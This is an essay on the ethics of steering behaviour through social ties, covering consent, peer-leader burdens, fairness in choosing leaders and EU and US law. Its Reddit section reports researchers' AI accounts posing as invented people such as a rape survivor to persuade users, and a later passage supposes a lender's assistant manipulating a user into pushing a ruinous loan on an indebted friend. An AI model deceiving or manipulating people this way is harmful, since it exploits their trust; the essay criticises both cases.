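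The argument from ownership works better for some answers than for others. "Ana is my friend" is partly about the speaker, but "Ana injects drugs" is about Ana, who may have shared it in confidence. Answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, because someone who combines them may be able to work out who a person is. *A Digital Network Approach to Infer Sex Behavior in Emerging HIV Epidemics* lists this as a main concern, alongside the lack of consent. The cautious approach is therefore the better starting point. It seldom prevents the research, and it makes researchers consider the risk to people who can't object because they don't know anyone has named them.

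Some studies let the contacts decide for themselves. In *Injection partnership characteristics and HCV status associations with syringe and equipment sharing*, people who inject drugs gave coupons to up to five people they had injected with, and anyone who came forward with a coupon gave their own written consent. But participants received $10 for each contact who passed the screening, which gave them a reason to pressure their contacts. A trial described in *Social network-based group intervention to promote HIV prevention in Uganda* asks participants with HIV to refer only contacts who already know the participant's HIV status, so that an invitation doesn't reveal it.

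These methods suit studies of particular relationships. An algorithm that looks for the best set of leaders needs a wider map, and a map that includes only volunteers may leave out important people. The Los Angeles team compromised by asking for all names and keeping only those of participants. This protected outsiders once their names were discarded, and the team could still build a usable map.

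### Consent for a whole group

When researchers compare whole villages or centres, some members of a group may find it hard to avoid the programme. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *The Ottawa Statement*, set out international guidance for such trials. They count someone as a research participant if at least one of these applies:

- The person is the intended recipient of the programme or of whatever the comparison group receives.
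- Researchers directly target the person by changing their surroundings.
- Researchers interact with the person to collect data about them.
- Researchers obtain identifiable private information about the person as data.

Participants must normally give consent. If researchers can't find them before randomly assigning the groups, they should ask as soon as possible afterwards, and before any programme activity or survey. An ethics committee may waive consent only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. The director of a drop-in centre could allow the centre to take part but could not consent for its clients, because the director does not know each client's wishes and the clients can decide for themselves.

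London, Taljaard and Weijer argue that in trials that assign whole groups but treat people individually, assigning groups is not enough to justify waiving consent. If it were, researchers could avoid asking for consent simply by choosing that design. Nix, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Informed consent in cluster randomised trials*, recommend deciding separately for each part of a study who takes part in it and whether a waiver is justified. In Los Angeles, that would mean making separate decisions about the survey, the list of friends, the training and the leaders' conversations.

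Ethics committees disagree about who counts as a research subject. *Variability in research ethics review of cluster randomized trials*, a survey in three countries, found that fewer than a third of committee chairs would treat residents as research subjects in a trial that targets whole communities, although those residents are subjects under the Ottawa guidance. Committees could therefore review the same peer-led programme very differently.

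### When someone else plans a talk between friends

People don't need a consent form to tell a friend to use condoms, but it is harder to say whether consent is needed when researchers have trained and paid the speaker and helped them set a goal for the week's conversations.

McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, discuss a similar problem in trials that train doctors to prescribe differently, which can affect patients the researchers never meet. Mann and Reyes had argued that all these patients are research subjects because the study changes their surroundings. McRae and colleagues disagree, arguing that the training affects patients only indirectly and that the doctors still have a professional duty to act in their patients' interests. They also fear that treating every patient as a subject would make useful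 trials impossible.

By the same reasoning, a leader's friends would not be research subjects unless researchers surveyed them or collected private information about them. The leader is free to say what they like, and the friend can change the topic or walk away. Asking for written consent before a chat about HIV would also destroy the informality that makes peers useful.

However, the comparison with doctors fails in two ways. A peer leader has no professional code or licence, and no legal responsibility for their friends' health. And the programme exists to change the friends' behaviour. McRae and colleagues themselves count residents as research subjects when researchers try to change their behaviour through their surroundings. Their example is an anti-smoking trial in 22 North American communities, which used mass media, public events and other local activities over four years. They add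 that researchers don't always need the subjects' consent, because such trials often qualify for a waiver.

Leaders' friends who haven't enrolled are still targets of the programme, so it seems best for a committee to consider the risks to them, though it can reasonably waive individual consent for an ordinary conversation about condoms or testing. A waiver is harder to justify if leaders have to pass on what their friends tell them. In Los Angeles, leaders discussed their conversations with staff every week, and the reports don't explain whether staff wrote down anything about identifiable friends. If they did, those friends would count as participants because staff had recorded private information about them, even if the conversations alone didn't make them participants.

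Existing guidance doesn't fully settle these cases. In *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 publications to prepare for an update and found 24 gaps. One gap is whether training someone to deliver a programme makes that person a participant. Another concerns "research bystanders", people affected by a study who meet none of the four criteria, such as those who live near a release of experimental mosquitoes. The Los Angeles leaders were clearly participants because they also took the surveys. A leader's status would be less certain in a programme that surveyed only the other members.

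### What leaders take on

A leader who attended the training and four check-ins, the most common number, received $140 for about six hours, or about $23 an hour. That doesn't count the time spent talking to friends. If those conversations took half an hour a week for seven weeks, the rate falls to about $15 an hour. The team paid for attendance, not results, so leaders had no financial reason to push a reluctant friend. But $60 for a single training session is a lot to someone without a home, and may lead them to accept a role they would rather refuse. Not paying them would hardly be fairer. It would help to explain the full task before mentioning the pay, and to let leaders stop without losing what they have earned.

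Besides the pay, leaders gained knowledge of HIV and practice in communication and leadership, which could be useful beyond the programme. Rice and colleagues designed the programme to empower the young people and called them leaders in their community throughout. But the trial's main outcomes did not include whether leaders enjoyed the role, argued with friends or felt worse when nobody listened.

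The best available evidence on these burdens comes from plans for a more demanding job, that of peer navigators, who help others find HIV tests, treatment and other services. In *Optimal characteristics of peer navigators*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked young people with experience of life on the street, health workers and community organisations in Canada and Kenya what a navigator should do. They held 53 interviews and 11 focus groups, and had 113 people rate a list of possible features. Of the raters, 92% considered a supportive environment for the navigators' own self-care essential, and 87% said the same of training.

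Burnout was the most persistent worry. One community worker in Toronto described how hard it was to go home when a young person who had just left the office might have nowhere to sleep. Others feared that an organisation would hire a navigator as a token and provide too little support, and that the navigator would then blame themselves for the failure. Participants recommended regular supervision, debriefing with colleagues and access to counselling.

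The role can also expose private facts. If everyone knows that the "peer" in a project for gay and transgender street youth shares its clients' background, the job title outs whoever holds it. One participant suggested calling the person an outreach worker and letting them decide what to disclose. Only 16% of those who rated the list thought it essential for navigators to declare past drug use. In the Los Angeles programme, friends might have wondered whether someone who suddenly kept bringing up HIV had the virus.

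Lee and colleagues gathered these views before the programme began, so the study shows which problems people expected but not how often they occur. Only about a third of those who rated the list were street-involved youth. A navigator's job is also much bigger than that of a leader with a half-hour check-in each week. But navigators would have an employer and colleagues. Some of the Canadian participants also wanted to hire only people whose lives had become more stable, whereas the Los Angeles leaders were still homeless or in unstable housing.

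Choosing leaders by algorithm can add to this problem. CHANGE accounts for a person's position in the network and the chance that they won't come, but not for whether they are in crisis, want the role or have friends who would turn on them. Someone who links two hostile groups may look like an ideal leader on the network map but be in a dangerous position. Staff could ask people a few private questions before inviting them and have the software replace anyone who shouldn't take the role.

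Serving as a peer leader may also strain friendships, as the loss of advice ties in some Honduran villages suggests. In future trials, researchers could ask leaders whether this had happened to them.

### Facebook's experiment with emotions

People in the Los Angeles trial at least knew that a study was under way, but people in two well-known social media experiments did not. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) reported the first in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. Software classified friends' posts as positive or negative by the words in them. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever they loaded the feed. For others, each negative post did. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts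 left out at random.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. The experiment shows that friends' posts affect what people write. It is weaker evidence about how people feel, since they may just be matching the tone of what they read.

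Kramer and colleagues argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Critics replied that nobody had told these users about the experiment or let them opt out, and that Facebook could not know who was already depressed. Defenders pointed out that Facebook's software always selects which posts people see, and that the company would have attracted less criticism if it had made the same change without studying it. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that a review board could properly have approved the study and waived consent, because the risk was minimal.

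Meyer's point about risk is plausible for most users, but it is less clear that the study could not have been done with consent. Facebook could have invited users to volunteer for a pool of experiments on the feed, without telling them which one was running, and explained everything afterwards.

Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board didn't need to assess the study because the university's researchers had not collected the data. After the protests, the journal published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper. Its editor wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and Facebook later announced stricter internal review of its research.

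### Invented people on Reddit

The second experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the users. The team reviewed the comments before posting them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the invented identities, which included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate program scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies.

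Users of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. In a draft paper, the researchers estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those written by people. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that, according to the draft, no user suspected that AI wrote the comments.

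A delta shows that someone publicly acknowledged a good argument, which may not be a lasting change of mind. The experiment also mixed argument with false testimony, so a reader might have conceded a point about sexual violence because they believed they were talking to a survivor. The deltas therefore can't show how persuasive the AI would have been if it had been honest about being an AI.

The researchers said that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks, and they considered the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Their argument has some merit, because covert propagandists won't ask for permission, and users who knew which comments came from software might have responded differently. But the team could have recruited volunteers and told them that some of the people they would debate might be programs. The moderators had helped more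 than a dozen research teams before. They said an acceptable alternative was an OpenAI study that used an offline archive of the forum, although an archive can't show whether a live reader would change their mind.

The moderators' role in the forum was the closest to that of a drop-in centre's director. They could have refused to let the forum take part, and said they would have, but they learned of the experiment only after it ended. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes the company's plans for legal action. The researchers abandoned the study.

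### What each person would need to know

An AI system that works through social ties can involve people in three roles. The system learns who knows whom from the user's answers, messages or address book. The intermediary passes on the message, and the contact is the person whose behaviour the system is meant to change. One person may have two of these roles, for example when a user messages a friend. The influence respects all three only if each learns the information in the second column of this table in time to refuse.

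| Person | What they need to know | Los Angeles trial | Facebook, 2012 | Reddit, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | That the system will use their ties to choose people, who wants this and what behaviour it should change | Yes, staff explained the use of the names | No | No ties used, but a program searched profiles without asking |
| Intermediary | That someone chose them for their effect on others, and what the task involves | Yes, through the invitation and training | No, friends wrote the posts without knowing that Facebook withheld some | Nobody real, the team invented the speakers |
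| Contact | Who is really speaking, and that someone else planned the approach | Partly, participants knew of the study but others depended on what the leader told them | No | No |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. A friend's advice usually isn't part of a campaign, and people rely on that when they decide how much to trust it. A poster about condoms is different because it is obviously part of a campaign, even if it doesn't explain why the health department put it on a particular street. A leader can make the connection to a campaign clear in one sentence: "I'm doing this HIV project at the centre, and they asked me to talk to people." The logo buttons in the first programme for gay bars had a similar effect, because they prompted customers to ask what the leader was doing.

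The experiments with an openly persuasive chatbot and with openly identified bots suggest that disclosing the attempt to persuade need not make the message less effective. But neither experiment tested a friend who says they are part of a programme. A trial of peer leaders could test this by having a random half of them mention their role at the start of each conversation.

Knowing about the system is also not enough if it relies on the contact's private information. Suppose a health agency pays for an AI assistant to encourage flu vaccination, and the assistant suggests that Ana ask Ben whether he has been vaccinated. Ana needs to know that the agency is behind the suggestion and why the assistant picked Ben. If she agrees, she can tell Ben where the idea came from, and he can ignore it. But if the assistant picked Ben because he had told it in a private chat that he was afraid of needles,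 only he could consent to that use of the chat. Ana could not consent for him, just as the people who took Cambridge Analytica's quiz could not consent for their friends.

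## Who is left out, and who answers for the choice

Consent protects people from unwanted influence, but it doesn't help someone who would have welcomed a conversation about HIV and never heard from a leader. An algorithm that maximises the number of people reached can leave out the same people every time, because small or poorly connected groups add little to the total.

In the nine-person network, Ana's group has six members and Gia's has three. If there is money to train only one person and p is 0.5, greedy selection picks Ana, who reaches 4.26 people on average, over Gia, who reaches 2. Nobody in Gia's group can then hear the message, because there are no ties between the groups.

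### A lottery between Ana and Gia

An organiser could instead draw lots, with odds that give both groups the same average chance of hearing the message:

1. If Ana is the leader, the average member of her group hears the message with probability 4.26/6 ≈ 0.710, and nobody in Gia's group does.
2. If Gia is the leader, the average member of her group hears it with probability 2/3 ≈ 0.667, and nobody in Ana's group does.
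3. If the lottery picks Ana with probability a, the two chances are equal when a × 0.710 = (1 − a) × 0.667, which gives a ≈ 0.484.
4. Everyone's average chance is then 0.484 × 0.710 ≈ 0.344, and the expected reach is 9 × 0.344 ≈ 3.10 people.

The lottery reaches 1.17 fewer people than always choosing Ana, a loss of 27%. Researchers call this loss the price of fairness.

Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization*, distinguish fairness before a random draw from fairness after it. A mother with one treat and two children can give each child an equal chance of getting it, but one child still goes without. If a programme runs many times with the same people, each group gets a turn. But at a drop-in centre, many of those who lose the first draw will have left before the next.

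With two leaders, the conflict disappears in this network. The pair with the greatest reach, Ana and Gia, gives each group about a 70% chance of hearing the message. The older method would choose the two most popular people, Ana and Ben, and leave out Gia's group, so an algorithm that maximises reach can be fairer.

Becker and colleagues simulate a network with a close-knit core of 50 people and a sparser periphery of 150. When the five people who first receive a message are chosen to maximise its reach, someone in the core has a more than 25% chance of hearing it, compared with about 5% for someone in the periphery.

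### What counts as a fair share

Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, propose two definitions of fairness. The first is maximin, which chooses the leaders that maximise

min over groups i of fᵢ(S)/nᵢ,

where fᵢ(S) is the expected number of people reached in group i and nᵢ is the size of the group. In other words, it does as much as possible for the group that does worst.

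This objective doesn't have diminishing returns. In the nine-person network, adding Gia first leaves the minimum at 0, because Ana's group still hears nothing, but adding her after Ana raises it from 0 to 0.667. Greedy selection therefore loses its 63% guarantee. Tsang and colleagues give a more complicated algorithm that approaches the same guarantee as the number of leaders grows, as long as there aren't too many groups.

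Maximin can also be wasteful. If one group has hardly any ties, the rule may assign most of the leaders to it for very little gain. Tsang and colleagues' second definition, group rationality, avoids this by requiring that each group do at least as well as it would if it took its proportional share of the leaders and ran its own programme. A well-connected group is therefore guaranteed more than a sparse one of the same size. But people with few ties to one another, who may need outside help the most, are guaranteed little beyond their own leaders.

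How well the rule protects small groups also depends on how the organiser rounds. With two leaders for nine people, the proportional shares are 1.33 for Ana's group and 0.67 for Gia's. Tsang and colleagues round up, to two and one, and no pair of leaders can then meet the rule for both groups. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) states the rule with shares rounded down, to one and none, so an organiser could choose Ana and Ben, reach nobody in Gia's group and still comply.

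Rahmattalabi and colleagues prefer a welfare function, which combines the groups' results into one score:

W = Σ nᵢ × uᵢ^α / α,

where uᵢ is the average chance of being reached in group i. When α is 0, the logarithm of uᵢ replaces uᵢ^α / α. At α = 1 the score is simply the total reach. The lower α is, the more a gain for a badly served group counts compared with an equal gain for a well-served one, and for very low values the rule becomes a version of maximin. For any α below 1 the score has diminishing returns, so greedy selection works again.

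The table applies these rules to the lottery between Ana and Gia.

| Rule | Probability of choosing Ana | Average chance in Ana's group | Average chance in Gia's group | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reach | 1 | 71% | 0% | 4.26 |
| Welfare function with α = 0 | 0.67 | 47% | 22% | 3.51 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 34% | 34% | 3.10 |

An organiser can't use the formula to decide which row is right. Rahmattalabi and colleagues suggest trying several values of α and choosing among the results, which at least makes the choice visible. They also prove that no function meeting their other conditions always favours the smaller gap between groups, even when total reach would not suffer. This is because ties between groups mean that a leader placed in one group can end up helping another.

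### What fairness costs in simulations

Tsang and colleagues tested their fairness rules on four real networks of homeless young people, each with 60 to 70 members. They chose 15 people as seeds to start the spread and set the probability of influence passing from one person to a contact at 0.1. They grouped people by birth sex, gender identity, race or sexual orientation. Greedy selection neglected small groups. For example, when the networks were divided by sexual orientation, one minority group got a single seed in one run and none in the others. The fairness rules reduced total reach by 5% to 13%.

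The loss of reach was larger on simulated networks of 500 people modelled on the Antelope Valley in California, where maximin across regions reduced reach by more than 28%. In theory, there is no upper limit to the ratio between the best possible reach and the reach under maximin. Suppose one group consists of a single person tied to one outsider, and the rest of the network includes someone with thousands of contacts. An organiser who can choose only one leader may have to pass over the person with thousands of contacts to satisfy maximin.

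Rahmattalabi and colleagues simulated a landslide warning programme in Sitka, Alaska, with 5,940 people in 16 groups defined by age, politics and how long they had lived there. Maximin reduced total reach by more than 40% in some cases. With the welfare function, total reach fell by 36% when the gap between the best and worst served groups was 4%, and by 5% when the gap was 26%. The loss of reach from fairness shrank as the number of leaders grew, much as it disappeared in the nine-person network when a second leader was added.

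Giving groups equal numbers of leaders does not guarantee them equal benefits. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, give an example with two groups of three. In the first group, all three people know each other, while in the second, two know each other and the third knows nobody. Each leader brings one unit of benefit to themselves and to each friend. With one leader per group, the average benefit is 1 in the first group and at most 2/3 in the second. In this network, no choice of leaders gives the groups both equal shares of the leaders and equal benefits.

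Large networks leave more room for both equal benefit and a high total. Du and colleagues used data on 1.6 million members of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and made 1% of them seeds, with equal shares for men and women. Choosing the best-connected people of each gender left a gap in benefit between men and women. Choosing different people within the same quotas almost closed the gap and kept 99% of the total benefit. On one kind of artificial network, however, the same approach kept only 66%.

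All these losses are calculated from models of how messages spread, and no field trial appears to have compared a fair choice of leaders with an unconstrained one. Newer algorithms, such as the one in *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2023), make the welfare approach practical for networks of more than a few hundred people.

CHANGE maximised total reach without a fairness rule. Tsang and colleagues, including three members of the Los Angeles team, published their analysis after the trial had finished recruiting. The trial's main results compare whole arms, so they don't show whether smaller groups benefited less.

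Adding a fairness rule to CHANGE would also take more data than it collects. Staff would have to record each person's race, gender or sexual orientation alongside their ties, and interviewing a fifth of the people at the centre could miss a small group. If staff picked 14 of 70 people at random, they would miss everyone in a group of four about 40% of the time. The people they interviewed might still name members of that group, but less often if the group keeps to itself.

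### Five decisions behind a list of names

If no leader reaches Gia's group, any of five decisions may be the cause. The goal may have been total reach. The organisers may have passed the group over because they measured a behaviour it had already adopted. Nobody may have named Gia in the interviews. The model may have assumed that messages travel further than they do. Or Gia may have been on the list, but staff could not find her and invited someone from Ana's group instead. The table shows who made these decisions in Los Angeles and who typically makes them on a large platform.

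| Decision | Los Angeles trial | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Social workers and computer scientists on the research team | The company, or an advertiser or campaign that pays it |
| Behaviour measured | The research team | The company, usually from what it can record |
| Network data | Researchers wrote the questions, participants decided whom to name | The company, from people's use of the service |
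| Model of spread | Computer scientists on the team | Engineers, or software that learns from past responses |
| Final list | CHANGE proposed people, who could decline by staying away | Software, often with no person checking each choice |

Several outsiders could have stopped the Los Angeles programme. The university's ethics board had to approve the procedures, and each drop-in centre had to agree to host the study. The team also regularly convened a community advisory board of researchers and representatives from each centre. Wilder and colleagues say the meetings were used to report progress, explain the methods and share information that might help the centres with other work. They don't mention a vote, a veto or seats for the young people themselves. The advisory board could raise concerns, but the researchers kept control of the goal and the method.

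This arrangement lets everyone blame someone else. A social worker can say that the software chose the names, and a programmer can say that it did what the team had asked. The ethics board can say that it reviewed the risks to participants, not the formula. The people who set the goal should be the first to answer for a neglected group, because anyone who asks for maximum total reach can foresee that small groups may be left out. Those who supplied the data or the model should answer for errors in what they supplied.

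The problem would grow if centres ran the software themselves, which Wilder expects them to do eventually. A centre would then answer to its clients for a model that it had not built and probably could not check. On a platform, the responsible party is easier to name because one company makes most of the decisions, but there is no equivalent of the drop-in centre, which can refuse to let the programme in.

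### The law and the friend of a user

Suppose a lender pays for an AI assistant to find customers. The assistant works out from Ana's messages that her friend Ben is deep in debt and trusts her. It suggests that she recommend the lender's ruinously expensive loan to him. Ana thinks she is helping Ben, who has never used the assistant. As of December 2026, several laws offer him some protection, but none was written for such a case.

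Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act come closest to covering the use of AI-chosen peer leaders to steer behaviour. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers extended this ban from individuals to groups. The second covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Fines for breaching Article 5 go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these limits for the article's latest addition, a ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent.

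The second ban could apply, because Ben's debts are an economic situation, a ruinous loan is a significant harm, and the wording doesn't require the system to communicate with him directly. The lender would reply that Ana made up her own mind and gave honest advice. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that a prohibited practice must go beyond "lawful persuasion". But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The court does not appear to have ruled on influence that passes through a friend.

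If the assistant promoted an overpriced phone instead, the harm would probably be too small for either ban to apply. A programme like the one in Los Angeles should also fall outside both bans. Its participants are vulnerable, but encouraging them to use condoms is meant to protect them.

The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. But if the assistant drafted Ana's message, Ben would see only a text from Ana.

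**Platform rules.** The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, and requires them to label advertisements. If the assistant were part of a platform, Ana should see that the lender had paid for the suggestion, but Ben would get an ordinary message from a friend, with no label. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and minors, and pay for a yearly independent audit. These duties could cover influence that spreads through friends, but they concern risks to society and are poorly suited to a case about one man's loan.

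**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Ben most directly, because it covers people whose data a company obtains from someone else. The company needs a legal basis for using what it knows about him, and must normally tell him within a month that it has his data and where it came from. It must also stop using the data for direct marketing if he objects, but he can't object to a use he doesn't know about. The regulation doesn't govern what Ana tells him. If the assistant had stored nothing about Ben and picked Ana only because she has many friends, he would have little to object to under the regulation.

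Political campaigns face a stricter EU rule. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must have collected the data from the person concerned and have that person's explicit consent. A campaign could not use Ana's address book to target Ben with an online advertisement. The rule may not cover a text that Ana, as a volunteer, decides to send him herself.

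**Proposed consumer rules.** On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which the EU's Parliament and Council have yet to debate. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would extend the ban on manipulative design from platforms to every business with an online interface. Paid influencers would have to disclose advertising in each post, and the companies that hire them would have to make sure they comply. The proposal defines influencers as traders who promote products for payment, so the influencer rules wouldn't apply to Ana.

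The proposal would also ban advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data, which includes health but not debt. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits it. Ben might instead rely on the general ban on unfair practices, which would take account of misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well the proposal would protect people from AI agents.

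**The United States.** No federal law appears to ban manipulative AI in general. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and expects paid endorsers of a product to disclose the payment. That would help Ben if the lender had misrepresented the loan or secretly paid Ana a commission. It would help much less against a political campaign, which is mostly outside the agency's authority. Some states go further. California bans bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Neither law covers an honest recommendation from a human friend.

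US courts have at least protected the intermediaries, the people whose names are used to reach their friends. When LinkedIn was sued over its reminder emails, the plaintiffs were the members whose names appeared on them, not the friends who received them.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to log every selection, including the goal, the data, the model version, the people proposed and any changes staff made. An investigator could then tell whether the software had left Gia out or staff had failed to find her. They could also rerun the selection on the same data with a fairness rule to see who the software would have proposed instead.

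The log would be sensitive, however. At a drop-in centre, it would show who the homeless young people are and who their friends are, information that the police or an abusive former partner might want. Organisers can replace names with codes, store the key separately and set a date for deleting the log and the key, although early deletion limits later investigations. If the software learns from millions of responses, the log may record that Ana had the highest score but not why.

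Outside auditors could check what the software maximises and whom it reaches. If they only counted leaders from each group, they would miss the unequal benefits that Du and colleagues describe. They also need to ask people whether the message reached them, because estimates from the organiser's own model would repeat that model's mistakes. In the Los Angeles pilots, the standard model was poor at predicting who would hear from a leader.

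It is hard to tell whether a small group has been neglected. If each of a centre's clients had an independent 40% chance of hearing from a leader, any given group of five would still have about an 8% chance of being missed entirely. Auditors would therefore need to combine several rounds before they could show neglect. Platform audits have a further problem, because the company usually pays the auditor.

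A right to refuse could let people tell a company not to use them to influence their friends, and not to use their friends to influence them. It would bind the company and leave friends free to talk to each other. But few people would look for a setting that lets them refuse, and those most at risk may be the least likely to find it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Digital Fairness Act still leaves too much of the work to users.

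It would be better for companies to ask people first, although refusals mean that fewer others get the message. If Gia hears the message but won't pass it on, one leader in her group reaches at most 1.5 people on average instead of 2. This is a reason to look for other ways to reach her friends, but it doesn't justify overriding her refusal.

Organisers could also monitor harm by asking leaders and other participants about quarrels, unwanted pressure or disclosed secrets, and pause the programme if problems appear. Someone outside the team should receive complaints, because a leader who depends on the centre for food may not want to criticise its staff. But monitoring can miss rare harms. The AI arm in Los Angeles had about 38 leaders, if the team trained 15% of its participants. If the role seriously harmed one leader in 100, there would be a 68% chance of no cases among those 38. Harm to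 friends outside the study is even harder to detect, because looking for it means collecting data on people who never agreed to take part. A platform has enough users for its operators to detect rare problems, but they often can't see what happens offline.

These measures don't determine how much total reach to give up for a neglected group. A stronger community advisory board, one that includes young people and can reject the goal, could decide that before the software runs. Its members could choose a row from a table like the one for Ana and Gia. But a board can leave out the same people as the algorithm. If the best-connected clients fill its seats, someone from Gia's group may never get one. Organisers would need to reserve places for small groups and look for members who aren't already well known.
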